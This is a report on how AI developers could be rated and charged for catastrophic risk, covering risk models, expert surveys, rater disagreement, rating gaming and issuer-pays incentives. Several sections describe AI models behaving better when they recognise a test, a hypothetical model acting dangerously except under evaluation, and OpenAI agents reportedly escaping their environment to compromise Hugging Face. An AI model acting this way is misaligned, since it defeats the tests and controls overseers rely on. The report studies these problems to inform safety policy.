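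Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how these numbers would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular hacking problems, discussed their answers, and estimated again. Because the nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

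A charge should cover only the harm that AI adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the number of gangs to 12 and their chance of success to 8%. Expected harm then rises by about $51 million, to $154 million. The $51 million covers all the AI models the gangs use, so to bill one developer, a rater would have to find out which models the gangs rely on.

### From one scenario to a whole domain

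*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) attempts the same kind of calculation for cybercrime as a whole. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Its measure of capability is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The paper estimates that public access to a model this capable would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

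The $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $67.9 billion result scales with it, so that uncertainty alone gives a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. Many of the other inputs are illustrative guesses by the researchers, who also ignored the help AI gives to defenders. That may be a serious omission, because $49.65 billion of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes. If AI defenses offset three-quarters of that amount, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

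All of these figures are far above $1 billion, the threshold at which property damage from a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's AI safety law. Anterola and colleagues use that threshold as a rough comparison, since their own figure is a yearly total over many small crimes. The estimate therefore gives decent support for charging developers something, but two reasonable raters could set charges that differ by a factor of ten. The researchers found too little evidence to give a figure for biological weapons.

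The most practical part of the model is the exposure factor by which it multiplies the harm. The factor is 1 for an AI model that anyone can use through the developer's service and lower if the developer restricts access. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, the restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. An auditor could test whether they do, for instance by measuring how often criminals get past identity checks or avoid the developer's monitoring. A rater could then reward a developer for a measured improvement even if the total harm remained very uncertain.

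### What the risk modelers have not settled

The experts at the workshop did not agree on how to show that such a model is right. Jackson and colleagues describe the dilemma that nobody can validate a catastrophe model without the outcomes it is meant to help prevent.

They suggested checking parts of a risk model instead. A randomized trial can measure how much AI helps novices at one stage of an attack, and a rater can compare the result with the model's estimate for that stage. This is worth doing, but small errors in the untested stages multiply. If each of the nine probabilities in the ransomware model were 20% too high, the overall chance of success would be about five times too high.

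Errors in different parameters can also be correlated. Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, but an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has two stages, and AI would give attackers either a 90% or a 10% chance of passing each one. We think the two values are equally likely. If the stages are unrelated, the average chance of passing both is 25%. If the AI is either good at both or bad at both, it is 41%. Modeling these correlations is laborious, because ten parameters have 45 pairs.

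Participants also worried about what the models leave out. Each one covers only a few chosen scenarios, so its total may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. An underestimate matters little when deciding which safeguard to install first, but it makes a charge too low. The models also describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders change tactics from month to month. Participants agreed that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, should trigger an update, but they did not agree on how often to update otherwise.

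Simulated experts make it practical to estimate thousands of numbers, but the rater is then asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are. Some participants had more faith in combining several imperfect models. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but still rank one safeguard as more valuable than another, which could be enough to guide a decision.

There is a reasonable case for publishing risk estimates even when they are poor. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company already makes a hidden estimate when it decides that its safeguards are good enough for a dangerous capability, and that outsiders can't criticize an estimate they can't see. Early risk estimates for nuclear reactors were also poor, but publishing them drew criticism that improved them. However, reactor engineers could learn from component failures, and their reactors didn't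 change every few months as AI models do.

### Trout's survey of experts and developers

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes getting the probabilities from a survey. The paper describes a mandatory government program for developers that train models above a set level of computing power, adjusted for how efficiently they use it. The government would cover disasters too large for private insurers, and developers would pay a fee for each training run.

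A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters. Outside experts and the developers would estimate the probabilities in a survey, probably once a year, and the fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey. A developer that skipped the survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in one. If respondents put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.01% for a particular run, the simplest fee would be the damage multiplied by the probability, or $100 million.

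Trout wants developers in the survey because they know things that outsiders don't. They could reveal what their private information implies about risk without handing over the information itself. Government inspectors would find it expensive to learn as much.

The revenue would pay for safety research through quadratic funding, which favors projects with many backers. The standard formula sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. A project that gets $1 million from each of four developers would receive $16 million in total, $12 million of it from the government, while a project that gets $4 million from one developer would receive no government money. Developers could cheat by backing each other's projects, so Trout would add safeguards against collusion here too.

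Trout presents the program as an alternative to Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms correlated with uninsurable ones. Trout objects that such harms may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the correlation badly, and that developers might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. A fee for each training run would be a clearer signal and, like any charge paid in advance, would work even for a disaster too large to compensate.

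### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Developers would save money by understating the risk, so Trout would pay respondents with a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer and also predicts how many others will pick each one. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score for a respondent who picks answer k is

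score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who picked answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of the shares that everyone predicted for it. The second part rewards accurate predictions by comparing the respondent's own prediction yⱼ for each answer with the actual share x̄ⱼ, and α sets how much this part counts.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above or below 0.1%. Everyone predicts that 20% will choose "above", but 30% do.

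| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1% | 20% | 30% | ln(30 ÷ 20) = 0.41 |
| Below 0.1% | 80% | 70% | ln(70 ÷ 80) = −0.13 |

With α at 1, everyone also loses 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction. The minority who chose "above" score higher than the majority, which could not happen under a simple majority vote.

The scoring favors honest answers because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suspect that other experts have seen them too, so she expects "above" to be more common than the average respondent predicts. Prelec proved that if everyone else is honest, being honest gives the best expected score. The proof assumes a large group of respondents who would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and have nothing to gain from their answers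 besides the score.

Developers do have something else to gain, so Trout's first remedy is to raise the payments until they outweigh that gain. The two answers in the example differ by 0.54 points, so if a lie would save a developer $10 million in fees, each point would have to be worth about $19 million. Experts who honestly chose "below" would then owe about $3 million each. The government could cover those losses with a flat payment to everyone, but that would make the survey extremely expensive.

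His other remedy, which is more promising, is to have the agency ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee. Understating the risk would then lower only its competitors' fees, but the developer would gain by exaggerating the risk to raise them. Trout would also make sure that the great majority of respondents are independent experts, which limits the effect of bias in either direction.

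### Shared mistakes and collusion

The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. If all the experts choose "below" and predict that the others will too, each score is ln(1) = 0, whatever the true risk. No expert loses money if a disaster later shows that the answer was badly wrong.

In a survey described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI wouldn't match top virology teams at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. Tests then showed that it already had. If every expert made a similar error and put the risk ten times too low, the fee would be ten times too low as well. A rater could reduce this problem by also asking questions that tests will soon settle, and giving more weight to the experts who answer those well.

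Collusion can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose 20 of the 70 respondents who chose "below" had agreed to predict that only 1% of people would choose it. Their false predictions lower the average prediction for "below" to 33%, so the actual 70% is much higher than predicted. The score for choosing "below" rises from −0.13 to 0.74, and the score for "above" falls from 0.41 to 0.09. An honest expert who expected this would have a reason to switch to "below".

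The 20 colluders each lose about 2.6 points for their very inaccurate predictions, so they would collude only if they gained more elsewhere, and lower fees could easily outweigh the loss. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers, and would stop participants from polling experts shortly before the survey. Such wild predictions are easy to spot, but a more careful group could spread smaller lies among more people. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

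A bigger weakness is that the survey's sample question asks only how likely a disaster is from an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. Trout recommends that the fee depend on that amount, so a developer that bought the $300 million safety measure would pay the same as one that didn't. He criticizes the US nuclear program for a similar flaw, since it based fees on a reactor's maximum power and gave operators no reason to reduce risk in any other way. Asking about developers with different safety grades could fix the survey, but the fee would then depend on how well the grades predict harm.

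### How far raters disagree

When there is no outcome to check a rating against, we can at least check whether raters agree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters that grade companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. The average correlation between two raters was 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier version of the paper with five raters found an average of 0.61, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings from Moody's and S&P.

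Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same thing with different indicators. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits. Another 38% came from differences in which topics the raters included, and only 6% from how much weight they gave each topic. Agreeing on weights alone would therefore barely reduce the disagreement. The study also found that a rater who liked a company overall tended to score it higher on individual topics, so the separate scores are less independent than they look.

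Berg (2025) argues in *Aggregate Confusion*, a later summary of the work, that the disagreement will last because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. A safety rating has one in principle, harm to outsiders, but the rater can't observe catastrophic harm in time. Forcing raters to use one method would make them agree without making them right. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG because it would lock in an imperfect measure and discourage anyone from improving it. They also found that the ratings, though noisy, contain some useful information, especially about stock returns.

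The two main AI scorecards agree surprisingly well. Five companies appear in both:

| Company | Rank in the AI Safety Index | Rank in SaferAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 |

The rank correlation is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match the index this well or better, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But both raters read the companies' safety frameworks and mainly reward careful risk management, so they could agree about which companies write the best policies and still be wrong about which will cause the most harm.

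A better test would use incidents that happen after the grades are set, because the AI Safety Index already marks companies down for past ones. A rater could freeze the grades, publish in advance what counts as an incident, and then check whether companies with higher grades had fewer incidents per million users over the next year. With only five companies, one year of results would show very little, but grading individual models or types of use would provide many more cases. Even then, the test would cover only common harms.

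## How developers can game a rating

A rating that predicts harm well today may predict it badly once it affects how much developers pay. Developers then have a reason to improve their rating as cheaply as they can, and reducing risk is rarely the cheapest way. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them to steer an economy.

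Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones publish a detailed safety framework. A developer with a framework then has a 75% chance of being careful, so the framework is useful evidence. If a discount for publishing raises those shares to 95% and 80%, the chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% for all developers. This can happen without anyone lying, because the discount gives careless developers a reason to write a framework.

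### Polished documents and missing falls

Documents are the easiest thing for a developer to improve. SaferAI's study gives a firm commitment more credit than "we may consider", so a developer can raise its score by changing a few words. It could also use a language model to draft a framework aimed at all 65 criteria in an afternoon. The new wording has some value because critics can hold the developer to it, but checking whether a developer keeps a promise takes a rater far more work than reading the promise.

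US nursing homes have worked under a rating like this since 2008. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that pays for much of their care, gives each home one to five stars. Independent inspectors set the starting number. Homes then report their own staffing and quality figures, which can add or subtract up to two stars. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied 1,219 homes in California from 2009 to 2013. The share that reported four- or five-star quality rose from about 40% to 60%, while the inspectors' stars hardly changed.

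That comparison proves less than it seems to, because CMS grades inspections on a curve, which keeps the mix of stars roughly constant even if every home improves. The study has better evidence. Self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with inspection stars in the same year, and of −0.09 with those of the following year. Patient complaints also followed the inspectors' view:

| Inspectors' stars | Stars after self-reporting | Average number of complaints |
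|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 |

Nursing homes whose self-reported figures raised their rating from three stars to five drew nearly as many complaints as homes that stayed at three. Part of this similarity is automatic because inspectors take some complaints into account, but it is still hard to reconcile with a two-star improvement in care.

The homes had good reason to want more stars. Five-star homes made $16.88 per patient per day and three-star homes $10.44, a difference of about $200,000 a year for a full home of average size. Some of that gap probably reflects better management rather than the stars. When Han and colleagues looked for individual cheats, their model flagged only 6% of the suspect records at its strictest setting and 12.5% at a looser one. The rating as a whole had become much less informative, but a regulator would have struggled to prove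 a case against most of the homes.

Leaving out bad results can distort a rating even more. CMS publishes each nursing home's rate of falls with serious injuries, using the home's own records. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, checked those records against hospital bills. The audit found 42,864 such falls in a year, according to slides from LTCCC (2026), a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall. A home that reports three of its ten falls looks safer than one that reports five of its six, so families who relied on the figures could have chosen the more dangerous home.

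LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025) notes that the share of falls nursing homes failed to report ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. Home health agencies did even worse, leaving out more than half, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls*. The audits don't establish how much of this was deliberate. A nursing home that keeps poor records gets the same benefit as one that hides its falls. A charge based on AI developers' own incident reports would likewise reward developers that don't look for misuse.

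### Practicing for the test

A developer that knows the test can train for it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. They trained a small model on different mixtures of data and measured how often it won comparisons on a related test. It won 23.5% with no leaderboard data and 49.9% when leaderboard data made up 70% of the mixture, but its score on a separate exam of general knowledge didn't improve.

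Similarly, a developer could train its model to refuse thousands of requests like those on a publicly available safety benchmark without making it much harder for a determined attacker to get help.

Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers could withhold weaker results, and publishing only the best score exaggerates a model's ability even if nobody trains for the test. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed parts of the study and said early testing helps developers find the versions people like best. That may be true, but the best of 27 scores needs to be corrected, or the chosen version retested, before anyone uses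 the score to set a price.

### Submitting a different product

Meta's case also shows how a rated version can differ from the released one. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the leaderboard. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. Meta had labeled the first version experimental, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized.

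Volkswagen secretly did something similar in millions of diesel cars. Their software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect laboratory tests. The emission controls worked fully during the tests and much less on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15–35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5–20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not easily explain the difference.

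Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after selling cars with the software for about six years. The software was in about 11 million vehicles worldwide. Regulators had tested the cars carefully, but under conditions the company knew in advance.

An AI developer could submit a model with strict safeguards for rating, then relax them for paying customers the next week. This is easier for AI developers than for makers of physical products, because they can change a product without recalling it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that ordinary updates can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. That would cover both honest and dishonest changes, provided the rater can find out about them.

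### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it. Tests often have features that give them away, such as an oddly convenient chance to misbehave, and a model trained on large amounts of text about AI testing may recognize them.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human participants. The study did not measure whether models behaved better when they recognized a test.

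Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that, in an automated safety audit, the model's output included statements that it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals for artificial situations, it misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good conduct depended partly on those signals.

The problem was growing in late 2026. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reported more signs of the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects this awareness to increase further as models improve.

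Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1% of risky situations, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of tests, the rater will measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure. If its successor recognizes 90% and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The developer appears to have halved its risk, so its charge falls.

A developer may not know that its model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. It may even have caused the problem by training the model to behave well in situations that resemble tests and then releasing the version with the best results. A rater that looks only for fraud would miss this problem because it can arise without any intent to deceive.

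### Outside the boundary and over the line

A developer can also improve its grade by moving risky work to where the rater doesn't look. If the rating covers only public products, the developer can keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where it can still harm outsiders. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment in August and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused part of its development of advanced models.

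The boundary of what a rating covers is hard to draw even when nobody is trying to get around it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Google DeepMind said the argument applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the system included the tools and long-term memory a model might use. Both questions affect how much damage the system could do, and a developer that paid a charge would have a reason to leave the answers vague.

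*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors assess the whole organization, including its internal use of AI. This closes the most obvious loophole, but auditors would need much deeper access. A developer could still license a risky model to another company, so the rating would also have to cover the model when other companies use it.

Cutoffs between grades allow a subtler kind of gaming, in which a developer just below a cutoff makes a small real improvement and collects a much larger discount than the improvement warrants. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that US car models cluster just on the favorable side of the fuel economy cutoffs for taxes and window labels, which suggests that manufacturers made small adjustments to qualify.

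A developer may not need the adjustment if it can retake the test. If it has a 20% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. It might also look for a more lenient rater.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would raise some of these problems. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and backed perplexity as a way to measure progress towards them. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

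A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability p to each possible next one. The standard formula is

log-perplexity = average of −ln p for the tokens that actually come next

A lower log-perplexity is better, and a score of 0.7 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects major new capabilities at around 0.68–0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing that 0.02 range would have taken 11 months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. A developer that made its score look 0.02 worse could therefore hide almost seven weeks of progress at the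 new rate.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A low perplexity on text the model hasn't seen is also hard to fake, because the model has to predict the text. But under a limit, developers would want a high perplexity, which they could easily get by making the model predict worse than it can.

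In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own, and set out three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. As the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) summarizes his reply, a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

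Kaplan also objects that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's general measure of capability (137 versus 149), so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

The last objection is that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. If that's right, gaming this limit could increase the risk instead of just concealing it. Lorica notes that Anthropic also warns in its reply that developers could use the time spent waiting at a limit to find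 better ways to train models.

A per-token limit would also treat companies unequally, because they split text into tokens differently. If two models make the same total prediction error of 1,000 on a passage, but one splits it into 1,400 tokens and the other into 2,000, their log-perplexities are 0.71 and 0.50. The second seems far past a limit of 0.70 that the first hasn't reached. Dividing the error by the number of characters would fix this. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would reach a simple per-token limit first. This gives Anthropic a reason to oppose such a limit, but that doesn't affect Kaplan's argument about gaming.

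The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would track perplexity along with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The extra measures would make it harder to hide progress, but a developer could also hold back on capability tests. The proposal mainly lacks enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman's post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or a penalty for developers that don't comply.

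### When cheating pays

Return to the developer whose $300 million safety measure would cut its yearly charge by $800 million. Suppose it could get the same grade with $20 million of cosmetic work. It would gain $780 million a year, so cheating pays unless

q × L > $780 million

Here q is the yearly chance of detection, and L is everything the developer loses if the rater catches it, including unpaid charges, fines and lost business.

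| Yearly chance of detection | Loss needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $1.56 billion |
| 10% | More than $7.8 billion |
| 1% | More than $78 billion |

With a 10% chance of detection each year, a developer can expect to cheat for ten years before anyone catches it and to gain $7.8 billion in that time, so the penalty has to be large.

The developer can't lose more than it owns. With $200 billion in assets, no penalty can deter it from cheating if the chance of detection is below 0.39%. To deter a company with $5 billion in assets and the same gain, the chance of detection would have to be at least 15.6%. Companies that couldn't pay for a catastrophe are therefore also harder to deter from cheating on their safety ratings.

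However, the developer in this example has an honest way to get the discount. The safety measure leaves it $700 million better off after its cost, counting both the discount and a $200 million reduction in expected liability. Cheating would gain it only $80 million more, so a 10% chance of losing a little over $800 million would be enough to make it buy the measure. The $7.8 billion penalty is needed only for a developer that has no affordable way to become safer. Funding research into cheaper safety measures would therefore reduce cheating as well as accidents.

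Very large penalties can also hurt honest developers. If a rater wrongly accuses an honest developer 1% of the time, a $7.8 billion penalty costs that developer $78 million a year on average. The risk of false accusation also reduces the benefit of being honest, so the penalty would have to rise to about $8.7 billion to deter cheating. False accusations are likely when a model can distort its own test results without anyone's help.

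Besides, companies may not think about penalties in this way. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but the company had cheated anyway, presumably because the people involved didn't expect to be caught. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, so raising q is the better approach.

### Making detection more likely

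Unannounced tests are the most direct way to raise the chance of catching a developer that cheats. A rater can buy access as an ordinary customer and test the product that people actually use. If each surprise test has an independent 10% chance of exposing the cheating, four tests a year raise the chance to 34%, and the loss needed to deter cheating falls from $7.8 billion to about $2.3 billion. The tests can be cheap; the West Virginia researchers reportedly worked with less than $100,000.

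But testers who try to break a model's safeguards look like criminals to its developer, which may ban their accounts or sue them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith testing, but attackers would try to claim it too. Testing through customer accounts also can't cover models that the developer uses only internally. And unannounced tests don't help much if the model can detect that it is being tested, so raters would also need to examine records of real conversations, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

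Rotating indicators makes practicing for them more expensive. If the rater draws each year's tests from a secret pool five times as large, the developer may have to do five times as much cosmetic work. That would cost $100 million, still far less than an $800 million discount, so rotation alone won't deter cheating. It works better against narrow training for a known test, because practice on one set of questions may not carry over to the next. But rotation also requires the rater to develop and check many more tests, and it makes grades harder to compare from year to year. Keeping some tests the same each year would help, though developers would soon learn which ones they are.

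An incident audit compares the developer's reports with records the developer doesn't control, as the inspector general did with hospital bills. For AI, these could include insurance claims, police reports and security firms' investigations. These records are much worse than hospital bills, because most reports of attacks don't name the model. Audits are also slow. The nursing-home report came out more than two years after the last fall it covered, and an AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period. CMS agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations, but the inspector general still lists them as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027.

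Inspecting a developer's safety claims closely takes skilled people. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the Google DeepMind case, with little help from the company. At that rate, reviewing three kinds of risk for four releases a year from each of 12 developers would take 48 people working full-time. At $25,000 a month each, they would cost about $14 million a year, which is tiny compared with the charges at stake. Finding 48 people with the right skills and no ties to the industry would be harder. Even a well-staffed audit may miss deliberate deception. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, only the highest of its four assurance levels would let auditors rule out serious deception by a developer, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

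Whistleblowers can reveal cheating that outsiders would miss. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of what it collects. On a $7.8 billion penalty, even the minimum reward would be $780 million. That much money would attract false reports and might tempt staff to let the cheating continue until the reward had grown, so an AI scheme would need to cap rewards. Developers might also tell fewer employees about safety problems, which would make the problems harder to fix. And whistleblowers can't report that a model recognizes when it is being tested if nobody at the company has noticed.

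Retroactive charges would deal with that case better. When a rater discovers that a grade was too high, the developer pays the difference, with interest, for every year the grade was wrong, whether or not the developer meant to mislead anyone. This cancels the savings from cheating, as long as the rater eventually discovers the error and the developer can still pay. But if the law allowed the rater to go back only three years, the developer in the example would repay at most $2.4 billion before interest, less than a third of its expected gain.

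Retroactive charges would leave honest developers with bills they couldn't predict, and investors would want to be paid for that uncertainty. The charges would also discourage a developer from looking for flaws in its own tests, since anything it found could raise its bill for past years. A rater could reduce that problem by waiving the interest, and perhaps part of the back charge, for developers that report an error before anyone else finds it.

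## Who pays the rater

Surprise tests and incident audits achieve little unless the rater wants to find problems. A rater that depends on the developer for its income has a reason not to look hard for them. Under the issuer-pays arrangement, which dominates the bond market, the party being rated chooses the rater and pays its fee. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) explains critics' argument that this arrangement distorts ratings when raters' fear of regulators or of losing a good reputation is too weak to prevent it.

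### Three honest raters and one published grade

Grades can drift upwards even if every rater is honest. For example, the hypothetical developer with a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion accident could get private opinions from three raters and publish only one.

| Rater | Estimated yearly chance | Resulting charge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15% | $1.2 billion |
| B | 0.20% | $1.6 billion |
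| C | 0.25% | $2 billion |

The three estimates are right on average. But the developer publishes A's estimate, pays A's fee and saves $400 million a year, a practice called rating shopping.

If raters' errors follow a bell curve, a developer that asks three raters and publishes the highest score will overstate its safety by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, a developer that deserves a 60 would publish about 66 after asking two raters, 68 after asking three and 72 after asking five.

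An insurer could subtract the points a developer gained by shopping if it knew how many raters the developer had asked. If it guesses, it will mark down developers that published the first rating they received, and those developers will start shopping too. Shopping also raises ratings most where raters disagree most, which is a problem for AI because two reasonable estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by a factor of ten.

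Over time, shopping also favors lenient raters. If one of three raters scores developers 5 points too high on average and is otherwise like its rivals, it will give the highest score about 48% of the time, so it will get nearly half the business. The stricter two can win some of it back by becoming more lenient.

Developers could be required to publish every opinion they commission. This would remove most of the bias, but a developer could still ask raters informally what grade to expect or work it out from their published methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for auditors, along with mandatory disclosure of financial ties.

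### What happened to bond ratings

Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it started charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

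The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year (about $222,000 in 2010 dollars). S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the fees influenced the ratings. The developer in the example would have about 1,800 times as much to gain each year.

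*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same change more favorably, finding that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. Both papers could be right, since fees from issuers can pay for better analysis as well as buy leniency. A rater of AI developers also needs plenty of money, so this is a reasonable argument for making developers pay, though a much weaker one for letting them choose the rater.

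Competition between rating agencies may have made bond ratings worse. Fitch, the third large agency, issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch grew at different rates. As its share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting default. By one estimate, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

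Becker and Milbourn doubt that Fitch did best in industries where defaults were harder to predict, because accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch did best as in others. Still, Fitch didn't enter industries at random. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reopened the question with further controls for that problem, so the two ratios aren't a settled measure of the harm from competition.

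Issuers shopping for the best rating can't explain much of the decline, because S&P and Moody's also rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition may have weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations. Honest ratings protect an agency's future profits, so an agency that expects smaller profits has less reason to be honest. This matters for proposals to have private bodies compete to certify AI developers.

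The rules for using ratings can also encourage companies to buy more of them. Until July 2005, a major bond index classified a bond by the lower of its S&P and Moody's ratings. It then added Fitch and used the middle of the three. If S&P and Moody's had rated a company's bonds on opposite sides of the investment-grade line, a favorable rating from Fitch could now get them classified as investment grade.

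### Mortgage securities before 2008

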